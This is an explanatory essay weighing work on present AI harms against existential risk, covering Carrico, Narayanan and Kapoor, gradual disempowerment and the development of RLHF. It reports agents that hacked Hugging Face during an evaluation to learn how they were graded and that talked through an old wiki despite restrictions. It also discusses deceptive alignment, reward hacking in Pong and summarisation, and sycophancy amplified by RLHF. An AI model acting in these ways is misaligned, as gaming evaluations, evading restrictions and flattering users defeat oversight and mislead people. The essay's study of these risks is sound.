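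Critics accused Jones of wanting to restrain the imagination. He replied that transhumanists had too little imagination, with "just one fixed vision of the future" that was starting to look dated. Carrico agreed, and pointed out that popular books published twelve years apart described much the same future and cast of characters.

These are good reasons to distrust anyone who gives a date for superintelligence, but weaker reasons to put off planning for it. If nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, we can't assume that it will come late or that people will have time to learn from the stages before it. The remedy for having one fixed vision of the future is to consider several, which requires more thought about the future.

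In *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015), Carrico noted that Jones, a physicist, had by then written several pieces against inflated expectations, alongside his work on public investment in innovation. A year later Jones collected his essays in a short free book, *Against Transhumanism*. In *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones* (2016), Prisco remarked that outspoken opponents of transhumanism often understood it very clearly.

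### Who learns and who decides

By October 2007 Carrico had two arguments, which he often combined. The first, about learning, was that the solutions people work out together for contemporary problems become an "archive" they will need when they face later ones, as he told "Utilitarian". The second was about democracy. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology", and that a commitment to democracy, diversity and fairness drove it. He objected to people who identified with an imaginary future and then tried to bring it about without consulting everyone else who had to live in it.

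The learning claim and the democratic claim can each be true without the other. Engineers in a dictatorship can learn from a plane crash and build a safer plane. A democratic public could decide, after a long and fair debate, to spend a tenth of its budget on preventing extinction. Carrico, who accepted democratic deliberation about such risks, could hardly have objected to the procedure. Of the two claims, only the learning claim, if true, gives a donor some reason to start with present problems, because the democratic claim is about who should decide rather than what they should choose.

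In *Debating Singularitarians*, Carrico argued that malware and lethal automation were best left to people who worked on present and emerging capabilities. He thought anyone serious about hostile machines should campaign against secret military budgets, support war crimes tribunals and try to make war unprofitable. This programme has little role for researchers who want to build a benevolent superintelligence before the army builds a bad one.

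O'Sullivan (2025) still presses the democratic objection in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacking technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everybody safe from it. That is a good reason not to let them decide alone, but it is weak evidence about the size of the danger, because a person can profit from a correct warning.

### Conditions for learning on the way

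An archive is useful only if people have time to fill it, they survive the events they record, and the entries apply to the next problem. Carrico assumes all three conditions in the essay without discussing them.

Extreme technology may arrive in stages, but the stages could be very short. Suppose the first lasts sixteen years and each later stage lasts half as long as the one before. However many stages there are, they will all fit within 32 years. A legislature that needs four years to respond to a new technology will barely keep up with the third stage, which lasts four years, and will fall behind in the fourth, which lasts two.

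To learn from their mistakes, people also have to survive them. Motorists and engineers have learned a great deal from car crashes because no single crash could kill everyone. If people learned to run a technology safely only after three serious failures, each with a one in ten chance of causing extinction, the probability that anyone would be left to apply the lesson would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. People would have to do some of the learning about such a technology in advance, through theory, simulation or tests on weaker systems.

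Finally, Carrico's argument depends on lessons from present technology carrying over to future technology. From years of dealing with malware, people have learned to patch software, keep backups and share warnings, and all these habits would help against a hostile AI that spread through computer networks. They have also learned that an attacker is usually a person who wants money and needs sleep, which could mislead them about an AI. How often such lessons have carried over in the past is a question for historians.

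Even if all these conditions hold, the argument doesn't establish where additional money should go. Firms, unions, insurers and ministries already have their own reasons to work on present problems. If they are going to fill the archive anyway, a donor who worries about superintelligence can leave that work to them and fund something that nobody else will. Carrico also needs the premise that many present problems will go unsolved without extra help. That seems true of some of them, but it has to be shown for each problem.

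### The lookout

Roko calls for somebody to keep watch for future dangers. People may become very skilled by working on present technology, but they cannot avoid a danger that nobody has noticed.

Carrico had replied that technology as a whole was not accelerating, and he similarly wrote in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* that there is "no such thing as technology in general". He is right about that, but Roko does not need every technology to accelerate, because even one that advances quickly needs to be watched for dangers.

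Much of Carrico's annoyance was about who would do the forecasting. He told "Utilitarian" that foresight would mean something different to a believer in democracy, like himself, than to professional futurists who favoured rule by experts. He wanted people to work on some capabilities that were only just approaching, so he accepted looking ahead as far as the next stage of technology.

Carrico wrote on 29 October that if anybody at the Singularity Institute seemed to be on the verge of creating a superintelligence, the authorities would close the laboratory at once and put the staff in jail, "and a good job too". But the police can do this in time only if someone has worked out beforehand what a dangerous project looks like, so his argument may depend on someone looking further ahead.

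The lookout argument still proves much less than Bostrom wanted, since no captain sends the whole crew up the mast.

### Without the near-zero estimate

Carrico was relaxed about the distant future because he did not expect a superintelligence to appear. In the 2007 comments, he considered two ways one might arise, deliberate construction and evolution from computer viruses. He put both so close to zero probability that he saw no point in comparing them. Elsewhere that year he denied being certain, but in 2013 he still wrote that people should no more expect a superintelligence from Moore's law than from a growing pile of sand.

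If the probability of superintelligence is close to zero, he hardly needs the learning argument. People should work on lost jobs and automated weapons because those problems already exist. The argument matters only if superintelligence has a real chance of arriving, say 5 or 10 percent, and in that case some of its parts are stronger than others.

Extreme AI would still come after less extreme AI, and each stage would still bring its own problems. Carrico's claim that little can usefully be said beforehand is harder to defend once researchers can test machines that show early signs of the problems feared from extreme AI. A researcher who studies why a present-day model deceives its testers is working on an intermediate stage, as Carrico recommended, even if she does it because she fears extinction. Her work is compatible with his 2004 essay, which allowed that great changes might come unexpectedly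 soon. But he can no longer be sure that the problems of extreme AI can safely wait until people reach that stage.

### AI as ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest recent case for working on present technology first, and they do so while expecting AI's capabilities to go on increasing indefinitely. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity. It treats superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea. It argues that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people can decide how much of it to give a machine, however capable the machine is.

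Narayanan and Kapoor explain the slow pace that Carrico took for granted. A new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to adapt to it. Each step takes time, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings before they gained much from it.

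Safety concerns slow the spread of AI further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a warning is too late to help. Hospitals that have been through this will want better evidence next time. People who look at the same figures disagree about whether AI as a whole is spreading as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

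Those who would work on present technology first also answer the worry about fatal mistakes. They argue that errors will come early and stay small, because organisations give a machine more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals the paperclips or ignores the traffic laws. Its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important.

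This works as long as good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones. A machine that behaves well only because it is being tested would pass the early stages and fail at the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this problem, called deceptive alignment, and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine the machine's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. These methods may work, but engineers have deadlines and may not solve the problem before the machine is given the important job.

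Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous damage by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observation settled whether it would. Their definition fairly describes the uncertainty about AI, and it also supports funding research to resolve that uncertainty.

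Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, then job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power are unlikely to threaten human existence but become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. This reverses the order that "Utilitarian" took from Bostrom, but it depends on AI being normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because so much of it is secret, so they offer no view on automated weapons, one of the present dangers that worried Carrico most.

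Their own examples also show that learning is not automatic. When a self-driving car hits someone, people can usually tell that the car was at fault. Cruise lost its licence to operate and fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo. Social media companies had no comparable setback, because researchers still argue about how much harm their recommendation systems do, and regulators were slow to act. This partly supplies Carrico's missing premise about problems that go unsolved without extra help, and it suggests that money may do the most good where harm is hard to trace.

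### Resilience

Since nobody knows which picture of AI is right, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing now to limit the damage from shocks they cannot foresee. They sort the measures into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Useful if superintelligence is coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, technical expertise in government | Yes |
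| Direct protection | Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading AI widely | Open models, competition, several regulators | Possibly harmful |

The first three groups offer something to both sides. A biologist who screens orders for dangerous genetic material does useful work whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about protecting computer networks, which helps against both criminals and a machine that is out of control.

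The two sides disagree about whether to spread AI widely. Someone who fears a superintelligence wants few people to be able to build one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power, create single points of failure, and be nearly impossible to enforce. They recommend cautiously pursuing policies that spread AI while staying ready to change course. Yet no government can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. This is a reason to consider long-term risks early, because a decision made at an intermediate stage may limit what anyone can do later.

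They also argue for a more measured version of Carrico's democratic claim, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that estimates of the risk from AI are not based on past cases or a reliable model, and often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to licensing laws based on such estimates, but it has less force against private donations for research, which restrict nobody.

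### Second thoughts

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept revising their case. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they wrote that they should have been clearer that resilience is meant for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves AI. They still doubted that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI systems themselves. They also wrote that an ideal title would have been "AI as Technology".

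The word "normal" still annoys people. Watters (2026) rejected it in a talk to educators, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But its author thinks they asked the wrong question, and that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. One can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs without accepting their view of catastrophe, and in the guide they themselves describe their arguments about the economy and about safety as largely separate.

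Incidents in 2026 challenged the safety half of this case. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, recount how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Other agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. The agents damaged outsiders while still being tested, which conflicts with the guide's claim that risks are realised when AI is deployed, not when it is developed.

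The incidents don't refute the case for resilience. People noticed and investigated them, and better security at the companies under attack would have helped regardless of the agents' motives. But the incidents do count against the comforting idea that a machine makes its early mistakes in private, before anyone relies on it.

In October 2026, Narayanan defended the general view in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The programme summed up his argument as the claim that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies "that we have a road map to deal with it".

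The following month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made a larger change of emphasis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and institutions will limit how fast it transforms society. They write that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central", with alignment as one part of a wider set of defences.

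Kapoor and his colleagues' first question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which they had barely discussed in 2025. They want early warning of what AI might do, so they plan to regularly give agents long, messy research tasks. In the first trial, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The team intends to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, which is roughly the work Roko had in mind.

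## The case that automation is part of existential risk

Some writers doubt the assumption, common on both sides of the dispute, that lost jobs do not threaten human existence. They argue that if machines do nearly all the work, people could permanently lose their influence over society. Such a loss, if drastic, would count as an existential catastrophe even if no machine attacked anybody.

Bostrom's account of existential risk could include automation. His 2002 list of existential risks includes a slow decline in which evolutionary pressures erode humanity's potential or its core values, and he warned that near-term choices might decide whether it happens.

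### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without people.

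In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers. People can buy things mainly because others pay them to work. If AI does their work more cheaply, they lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence over what the economy produces.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may take over both kinds of work. In their account, managers replace staff because their competitors do, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which makes it easier to replace the remaining workers. They do not assume that AI's abilities will leap suddenly or that machines will plot against people.

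Culture has also depended on people. A belief that led all its followers to starve would die out with them. But if AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a belief could spread even while it ruined the people who held it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes a milder version, in which people working with AI produce work that departs from human values but still outcompete people working alone.

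The result could be relative disempowerment, where people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer decide much. It could also be absolute disempowerment, where AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Neither necessarily follows from the spread of robots alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence, and they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. The second is much harder to establish, because people have lost and regained political power many times.

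### A treasury that does not need workers

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, with $80 billion coming from taxes on wages and workers' purchases and the rest from taxes on company profits. AI then replaces almost all workers. The economy doubles and the government raises $200 billion a year, but only $10 billion comes from workers. Suppose also that schools cost $10 billion a year, and without them the taxes from workers would be a fifth lower.

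| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from workers | $80bn | $10bn |
| Taxes from companies | $20bn | $190bn |
| Workers' taxes lost in a month-long general strike | $6.7bn | $0.8bn |
| Effect of schools on the budget | +$6bn | −$8bn |

A ruler who cared only about revenue would pay for schools and negotiate with strikers before automation. Afterwards he would close the schools, and he could wait for the strikers to give up. A real government need not behave like this. It is twice as rich after automation and can easily afford the schools, and voters may insist on them. But the voters would have to rely on their votes, because the government would no longer have a financial reason to keep them educated and at work.

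Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens. Rulers there can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and they need less from everyone else. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive easy revenue if people build them first. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its citizens.

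Votes also matter less if a government can safely ignore them. A government that cancels an election needs soldiers and police to enforce its decision, and some of them may refuse. Automated forces would remove that check, which is one way today's work on automated weapons could have permanent effects.

### Repairs that move the problem

The usual remedy for lost wages is to tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income, as Brain proposed. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, but they warn that redistribution can shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to finance the government would live on its payments, which officials could threaten to cut. A basic income might therefore end poverty but leave people with less power than they had as badly paid workers.

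*Position* (2026) recommends a "token tax", a form of robot tax, and urges legislators to pass it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. This timing makes sense because people can bargain harder while the economy still needs them. But the tax would also make the state depend on revenue from AI, which is the condition it is meant to guard against. Brain's national mutual fund, which would hold part of every corporation, might be safer if citizens owned the shares outright and courts protected their ownership.

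Institutions can weaken each other as well. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising against the rules that slow them down, and then grow richer. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process begins with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still dispute how much harm those algorithms have done, so this is weak support for the claim that the process begins with culture.

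*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that when an industry collapses, officials turn their attention to emergency relief while the slower loss of people's place in the economy goes unchecked. This complicates the case for starting with present problems, because emergency relief is a standard response to lost jobs.

Two papers describe how the loss could become permanent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), companies hand decisions to AI one at a time because refusing would lose them business, until nobody has the skills to take the decisions back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) imagines a world with high taxes and generous redistribution, where people do not revolt because automation has improved their lives. By the time they see the pattern, switching off the machines would collapse the economy. Governments try to agree on limits,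 but any country that cheats gains a decisive advantage. These obstacles to recovery are plausible, but the scenarios are imagined, and neither shows that people could not rebuild their skills or reduce their dependence over several decades.

### Owners, voters and resistance

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) expresses the economic part of the argument in equations. It defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to people, and it assumes that their wages fall exponentially as artificial general intelligence (AGI) does more of the work:

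w = w₀e^(−λA),

where w₀ is the original wage, A is the share of labour done by AGI, and λ sets the speed of the fall. If λ is 3, wages have dropped by 78 percent when machines do half the work. Human power then collapses, but only because the model assumes falling wages from the start. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a different path, in which wages rise for a while and collapse before automation is complete. If they are right, rising wages are not a sign of safety.

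The definition of power is also too narrow. A landlord who has never had a job would have no economic power by this measure, even if she owned many buildings.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, mainly objects that humans would still own the capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to those human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition among easily copied machines may drive those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax them at more than half. The notes therefore predict that power will become highly concentrated among a few people, rather than that all humans will lose it. As long as their AI systems tell them the truth, the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies should be able to see a loss of power by all humans coming, and because there are only a few dozen of them, they could probably agree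 to stop it. The notes rate scenarios in which AI is technically aligned and all humans still lose power as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would be disempowered, but a cashier who owns no shares could still be disempowered. If a few dozen people ruled everyone else for ever, the loss might well be drastic and permanent enough to count as an existential catastrophe. According to the notes, the same economic and political pressures could bring this about without anyone deliberately seizing power.

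Ownership may not last either. In an interview with Wilbin, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* compared future owners to a king who owns everything on paper but has become a figurehead. A small group might hold title to a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's while producing and deciding nothing. He granted that machines might still respect property rights, since keeping people alive would be very cheap. *Gradual Disempowerment* also cites the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. The example shows that an owning class can lose its position, but because the entrepreneurs were also people, it doesn't show that machines could take it.

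The blogger thezvi goes much further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treating gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if AI systems do what their users and developers intend. He thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts the chance of extinction by this route at 50 percent, on top of the other dangers from AI. Such widely differing guesses suggest that nobody has strong enough evidence to settle the question.

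*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes a case for waiting, since a slow problem becomes easier to understand as it develops, and people might by then have powerful AI to help them solve it. The point about understanding is sensible, but people may also have less power to act by then. In the treasury example, a strike loses most of its force between the first column and the second, so reforms that depend on popular pressure may have to come early.

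People might also resist long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, movements and political conflicts that have redirected earlier technologies. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their place to AI may organise against it before that happens. Jedlička's criticism is fair, though *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss strikes, protests and regulation, mostly to explain why they might fail. He thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions, so he does not promise a peaceful correction.

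### A collapse with many causes

Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis. On this view, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or ruins humanity's future. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

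Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed for a proper basic income. Forged videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust, and trading algorithms make financial crashes worse. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars because governments cannot cooperate. No single machine caused all this, and most of the problems would have been manageable alone.

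Kasirzadeh argues that mass unemployment makes society fragile, so that it copes badly with the blackout. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that unemployment takes away people's bargaining power, which could happen even if society ran smoothly and never had a blackout. A good welfare system might prevent much of the first danger while leaving the second in place.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or ruining its future. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but economies and supply chains recovered from it, so it offers no evidence that a global collapse would be permanent.

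She recommends central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. To guard against an accumulative one, she recommends a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

### Proposals for peace

Before anyone had worked out these scenarios in detail, several researchers tried to settle the dispute between people concerned with present AI and those concerned with its distant future. The researchers differed on how much the two groups really disagreed.

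Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. He noticed that they often share the moral principle that all people count equally. This principle leads one person to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing and another to neglect it in favour of the far larger number of people not yet born. He proposed a new division between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. The societalists would encourage researchers to care about the effects of their work, study technical problems that weak and powerful systems share, and build up expertise in government. He advised them to emphasise near-term AI, since researchers and officials already care about it. Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, suggested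 the period between the near and long term as common ground.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh kept the distinction between the two camps but asked them to learn from each other. They argued that people worried about the far future should pay attention to today's policies and research, which could shape what happens later, and that people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. Their argument partly supports both Carrico and Roko.

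In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that dividing AI concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" conflates four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Someone who studies whether today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible is working on present technology with distant effects, and fits neither label. Lost jobs can likewise be a temporary hardship or the beginning of permanent disempowerment. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to state what they actually disagree about. They give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued against Bostrom by citing experts who did not expect superintelligence soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon.

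Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, gave nearly the opposite advice, at least for urgent policy. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, a campaigner who wants limits on military AI to protect civilians today can support the same treaty as one who fears that armies will eventually lose control of it. Stix and Maas worried that politicians would treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. They cited the scientists whose agreement on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

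They acknowledged that an agreement of this kind may break down when circumstances change, or cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They also acknowledged that it may become a slogan about "responsible AI" that commits nobody to anything. Their method suits campaigners who need a law passed this year, but the open disagreement that Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted is more useful to a foundation deciding which of two projects to fund.

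### The badly guarded robot

Baum urged the two camps to stop arguing about which effects of AI matter most and to work on its effects in general. A foundation that can pay only one salary has to choose among those effects, and some of them have nothing to do with existential risk. For example, an unfenced factory robot can crush a worker's hand, but an inspector can require a fence, and no plausible series of events leads from the missing fence to a permanent loss of human influence. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk from AI has existential implications.

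An automation problem belongs with existential risk only if it is reasonably likely to lead to a permanent loss. One could invent a story in which the injured worker loses faith in the government, her anger helps to elect a demagogue, and he hands his police force over to the machines, but that story is no better than Professor Zed's goofog.

Job loss has a more believable route to existential catastrophe, but much of the usual help for displaced workers does little to block it. Retraining a cashier is worthwhile for her sake, though it will not protect her bargaining power if machines soon take her next job too. Spreading ownership, defending elections, keeping humans in the police and the army, and measuring the problem are more relevant. For measurement, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend unsupervised.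 They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A donor therefore knows as little about what another million dollars would achieve here as she does about what it would achieve in work on superintelligence.

Putting everything under one heading can hide these differences. Suppose a foundation merges its programmes on workplace safety and catastrophic risk into a single $10 million fund for "AI risk", and spends $9 million of it on guards for factory robots. Its annual report will show $10 million for AI risk, although only $1 million went to problems that might become permanent. The guards may be well worth buying, but the case for them is that they prevent injuries.

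## Whether solving present problems prepares people for later ones

Transfer is the degree to which skills, tools and institutions built for present problems also help with later, more extreme ones. For example, a guard on a factory robot prevents injuries, but if Carrico was right, the people who design it, fit it and argue about its cost are also learning things that will help somebody with far more dangerous machines. The more transfer there is, the more spending on the safety of ordinary robots provides some protection from a superintelligence besides preventing injuries.

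Nobody has measured how often, in general, lessons from solving one problem help with later ones. A handful of cases can't establish that rate, because anyone could pick only the successes or only the failures, but they can show how a lesson is carried from one problem to the next and what prevents that.

### A backflip in under an hour

Programmers often train a simulated robot by reinforcement learning. The robot tries things, a formula called a reward function scores the results, and the robot shifts towards whatever scored well. Writing the formula is the hard part. Hardly anyone could define a good backflip in terms of joint angles, though most people recognise one when they see it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced the formula with people's judgements.

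A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the robot trains to raise the reward model's score. New clips of the improved robot then go back to the person. The reward model turns scores into predictions with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)),

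where R_A and R_B are the total scores of the two clips. A clip that scores 2 should beat a clip that scores 1 about 73 percent of the time. If people choose it less often than that, training moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, since raters slip even when the difference is obvious.

The method needed surprisingly little feedback:

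| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Success |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Success for much of the time |

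People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the programs did. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing. The results for the last three tasks are a little less impressive than they look, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When they compared clips only at the start, the program that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the program was optimized for that part.

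### From Atari games to chatbots

Two years later, several of the same researchers tried the method on language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took GPT-2, an early language model, and asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text. Five thousand choices were enough to train the model to write in a particular style, such as a cheerful one, while training it to summarize took 60,000. People preferred the style-trained model's writing to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

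As with Pong, collecting fresh judgements throughout training helped on the harder of these tasks. It made little difference to style, but on one set of summaries raters preferred the model trained that way 71 percent of the time. The summarisation models also found another way to exploit a score, which was to copy mostly whole sentences from the article. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and some apparently took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Raters preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the article's first three sentences.

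Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-3, a much larger model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. Raters preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these papers among those that shaped the method developers use today, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

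So a technique worked out on toy robots improved a commercial product less than five years later. Few examples of transfer are clearer, but this one is awkward for Carrico. Christiano and colleagues began their paper with the worry, which they credited to Bostrom among others, that powerful systems might pursue goals at odds with human values. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a plan for extending the method, described a technique that could not keep up with machines far better than people as only a "stopgap". The backflip was a present problem that researchers chose partly because they had a distant one in mind. That may be why the technique transferred so well, and it means the example tells us little about factory guards, which are not designed as practice for later problems.

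Ouyang and colleagues defended their work in terms that Carrico might have used. They said they were improving existing systems instead of "focusing abstractly" on ones that did not exist, and that this gave them prompt, clear evidence of what worked. They also admitted that their work did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

### Answers that people cannot judge

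Leike and colleagues' plan assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of backflips but less true of long legal arguments or proofs, where a rater may be unable to tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

The problem begins well before that, with answers that raters could check but would rather not. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with a user's false beliefs. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability is reweighted by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose that a model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, and that the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. After training, the model agrees 54 percent of the time if β is 1, and 76 percent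 if β is 2. A model that always corrected the user before training would not change, because there would be no agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues traced the extra point to the raters, who sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with the user. Such extra credit for agreement was common in their experiments and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up. They also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop flattery from increasing. This is the kind of ordinary engineering on a present problem that Carrico recommended.

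A penalty does not help when the rater cannot judge the answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that people may give low marks to a correct answer because they cannot follow it. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, spoke in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton likened supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that they described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

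Leike and colleagues had expected the difficulty and proposed that trained models help people judge the next, more capable ones. Ouyang and colleagues mention an early trial in which models summarised whole books, which few raters have time to read. The proposal keeps the old method useful for longer, but it depends on the helper models' judgement. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models and judges that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

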